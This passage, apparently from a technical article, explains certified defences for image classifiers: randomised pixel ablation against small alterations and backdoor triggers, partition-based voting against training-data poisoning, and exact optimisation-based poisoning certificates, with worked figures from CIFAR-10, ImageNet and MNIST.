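Any of these treatments may fail against an attacker who designs the alteration to survive it. A certificate rules out such a failure within a stated limit. Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation provides certificates whose limit is a number of changed pixels.

The method makes many copies of the image, keeping a random selection of pixels in each and hiding the rest. A network trained on such incomplete images classifies every copy, and the method returns the most common class. Hidden pixels need their own code because black is a real colour, so every pixel has six values: red, green, blue and the inverse of each. A black pixel is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, while a hidden one is six zeros.

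Suppose each copy keeps 75 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A given pixel then appears in 75/1,024 = 7.3% of the possible copies. An attacker who changes that pixel can affect only those copies, so the winning class loses at most 7.3 percentage points of the vote. If it had more than 57.3%, it keeps more than half and still wins.

If the attacker changes ρ pixels, the share of copies containing at least one of them is

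Δ = 1 − C(1024 − ρ, 75) / C(1024, 75)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from n. The winning class needs more than 50% + Δ.

| Changed pixels | Copies affected | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | over 57.3% |
| 5 | 31.7% | over 81.7% |
| 7 | 41.4% | over 91.4% |
| 9 | 49.7% | over 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | impossible |

There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi used 11,000 random ones per image and calculated certificates that hold with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the method classified at least half of the test images correctly and certified them against changes to seven or more pixels. Its accuracy was 78.25%, compared with 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Keeping 150 pixels in each copy raised accuracy to 85.22% but lowered the median certificate to four pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate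 of 16 pixels and reduced accuracy from 76.15% to 61.00%.

Keeping fewer pixels extends the certificates to cover more changed pixels but lowers accuracy further. According to *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), a network given 25 pixels per copy classified 68.28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had certificates against 25 changed pixels for 13.28%. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a non-random method that divides the pixels into separate groups and takes one vote from each, so that each changed pixel can affect only one vote.

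Levine and Feizi designed the method to defend against evasion, but their proof makes no assumption about how the network was trained, so it also covers a network with a backdoor. If an image has a certificate for one pixel, adding a one-pixel trigger can't change the network's output. The certificate doesn't show that the output is correct, because poisoned training data may already have made it wrong. It also doesn't protect against a faint pattern that changes every pixel.

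### Voting among models trained on separate data

A similar vote can protect against poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training records into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Adding or deleting a record affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

A record's content determines which part it goes into. For images, the program adds up all the pixel values, divides the sum by the number of parts and uses the remainder to choose the part. Altering an image can therefore move it to another part, which affects two models. In the certificate, one altered image counts as a deletion and an addition.

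Suppose 30 of 50 models answer "frog" and 11 answer "airplane". Each altered image can change at most two votes, so after four alterations "frog" still leads by at least 22 to 19. A fifth could put "airplane" ahead by 21 to 20, so the prediction is certified against up to four altered images.

Each model has little to learn from, so the method costs a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Models | Images per model | Accuracy | Median certificate, additions or deletions |
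|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | none |

Altering an image counts as one deletion and one addition, so nine additions or deletions correspond to only four altered images. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from few examples. On the MNIST digit dataset, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 models and reached 93.36% accuracy, with a median certificate of 509 additions or deletions, or 254 altered images.

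If attackers can only edit records in place and can't reorder them, a developer could improve these numbers by assigning records to parts by their position in the file instead of their content. An altered image would then stay in its part and affect only one model, so the same lead in votes would protect against about twice as many altered images.

Levine and Feizi also describe a version that lets every model learn from all the images and restricts only the labels. Its results are much better, with 1,000 models reaching 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. But it assumes that the images are untouched, so it offers no protection against in-place changes to them.

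The vote can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger would not fool models trained on unpoisoned data.

A guarantee that holds only up to a certain number of altered records doesn't cover an attack on a whole class. If someone marks all 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models trains on about 100 airplanes, all of them marked. Every model can learn the pixel, and the models may then agree on the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues altered only 20 images, but that is also well above the median limit of four. The vote might resist their attack, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

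Measuring the total size of the change doesn't solve this problem. Levine and Feizi describe another method whose certificates cover all changes to the training set up to a combined L2 size. The largest size reported was 2, for 13,007 images of two digits. Lowering one blue value by 200 in each of 5,000 images has a combined L2 size of 200/255 × √5,000, or about 55.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the voting method by training the models on overlapping combinations of smaller parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn as much as possible from few examples. If the conjecture is right, much larger certificates would require models that need less data.

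### Exact certificates for very small models

Sosnin and colleagues (February 2026) calculate the worst damage an attacker could do to an ordinary training procedure, without splitting the data or taking a vote. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. For each record i, a variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker alters the record and 0 if not. The altered values x̃ᵢ must satisfy

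xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ

where ε is the largest change allowed to any value. The sum of all the sᵢ may not exceed n, the number of records the attacker can alter.

A solver then searches for more damaging attacks while lowering the proven upper limit on the damage. If the most damaging attack it finds reaches that limit, the result is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, but the true worst case may be less severe. The result applies to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training records, so a different random start needs a new calculation.

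All the models in the experiments have a single linear layer, and the data sets are tiny.

| Data set | Training records | Measurements per record |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 4 |
| Half-moons (artificial points) | 100 | 2 |
| Diabetes patients | 320 | 10 |

With a limit of one hour per problem, the solver could prove the exact worst case on the half-moon data only for fewer than six changed labels. The attacker can alter 320 numbers in the iris data, compared with about 154 million in the CIFAR-10 training set. Faster, approximate methods exist for larger models, but they could not guarantee a single correct answer on these small data sets.

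The experiments also omit the attack that matters most for small in-place changes, in which the attacker changes the content slightly and keeps the labels. The formulas cover this attack, but in the reported tests the attacker either replaces whole records or changes only the labels.
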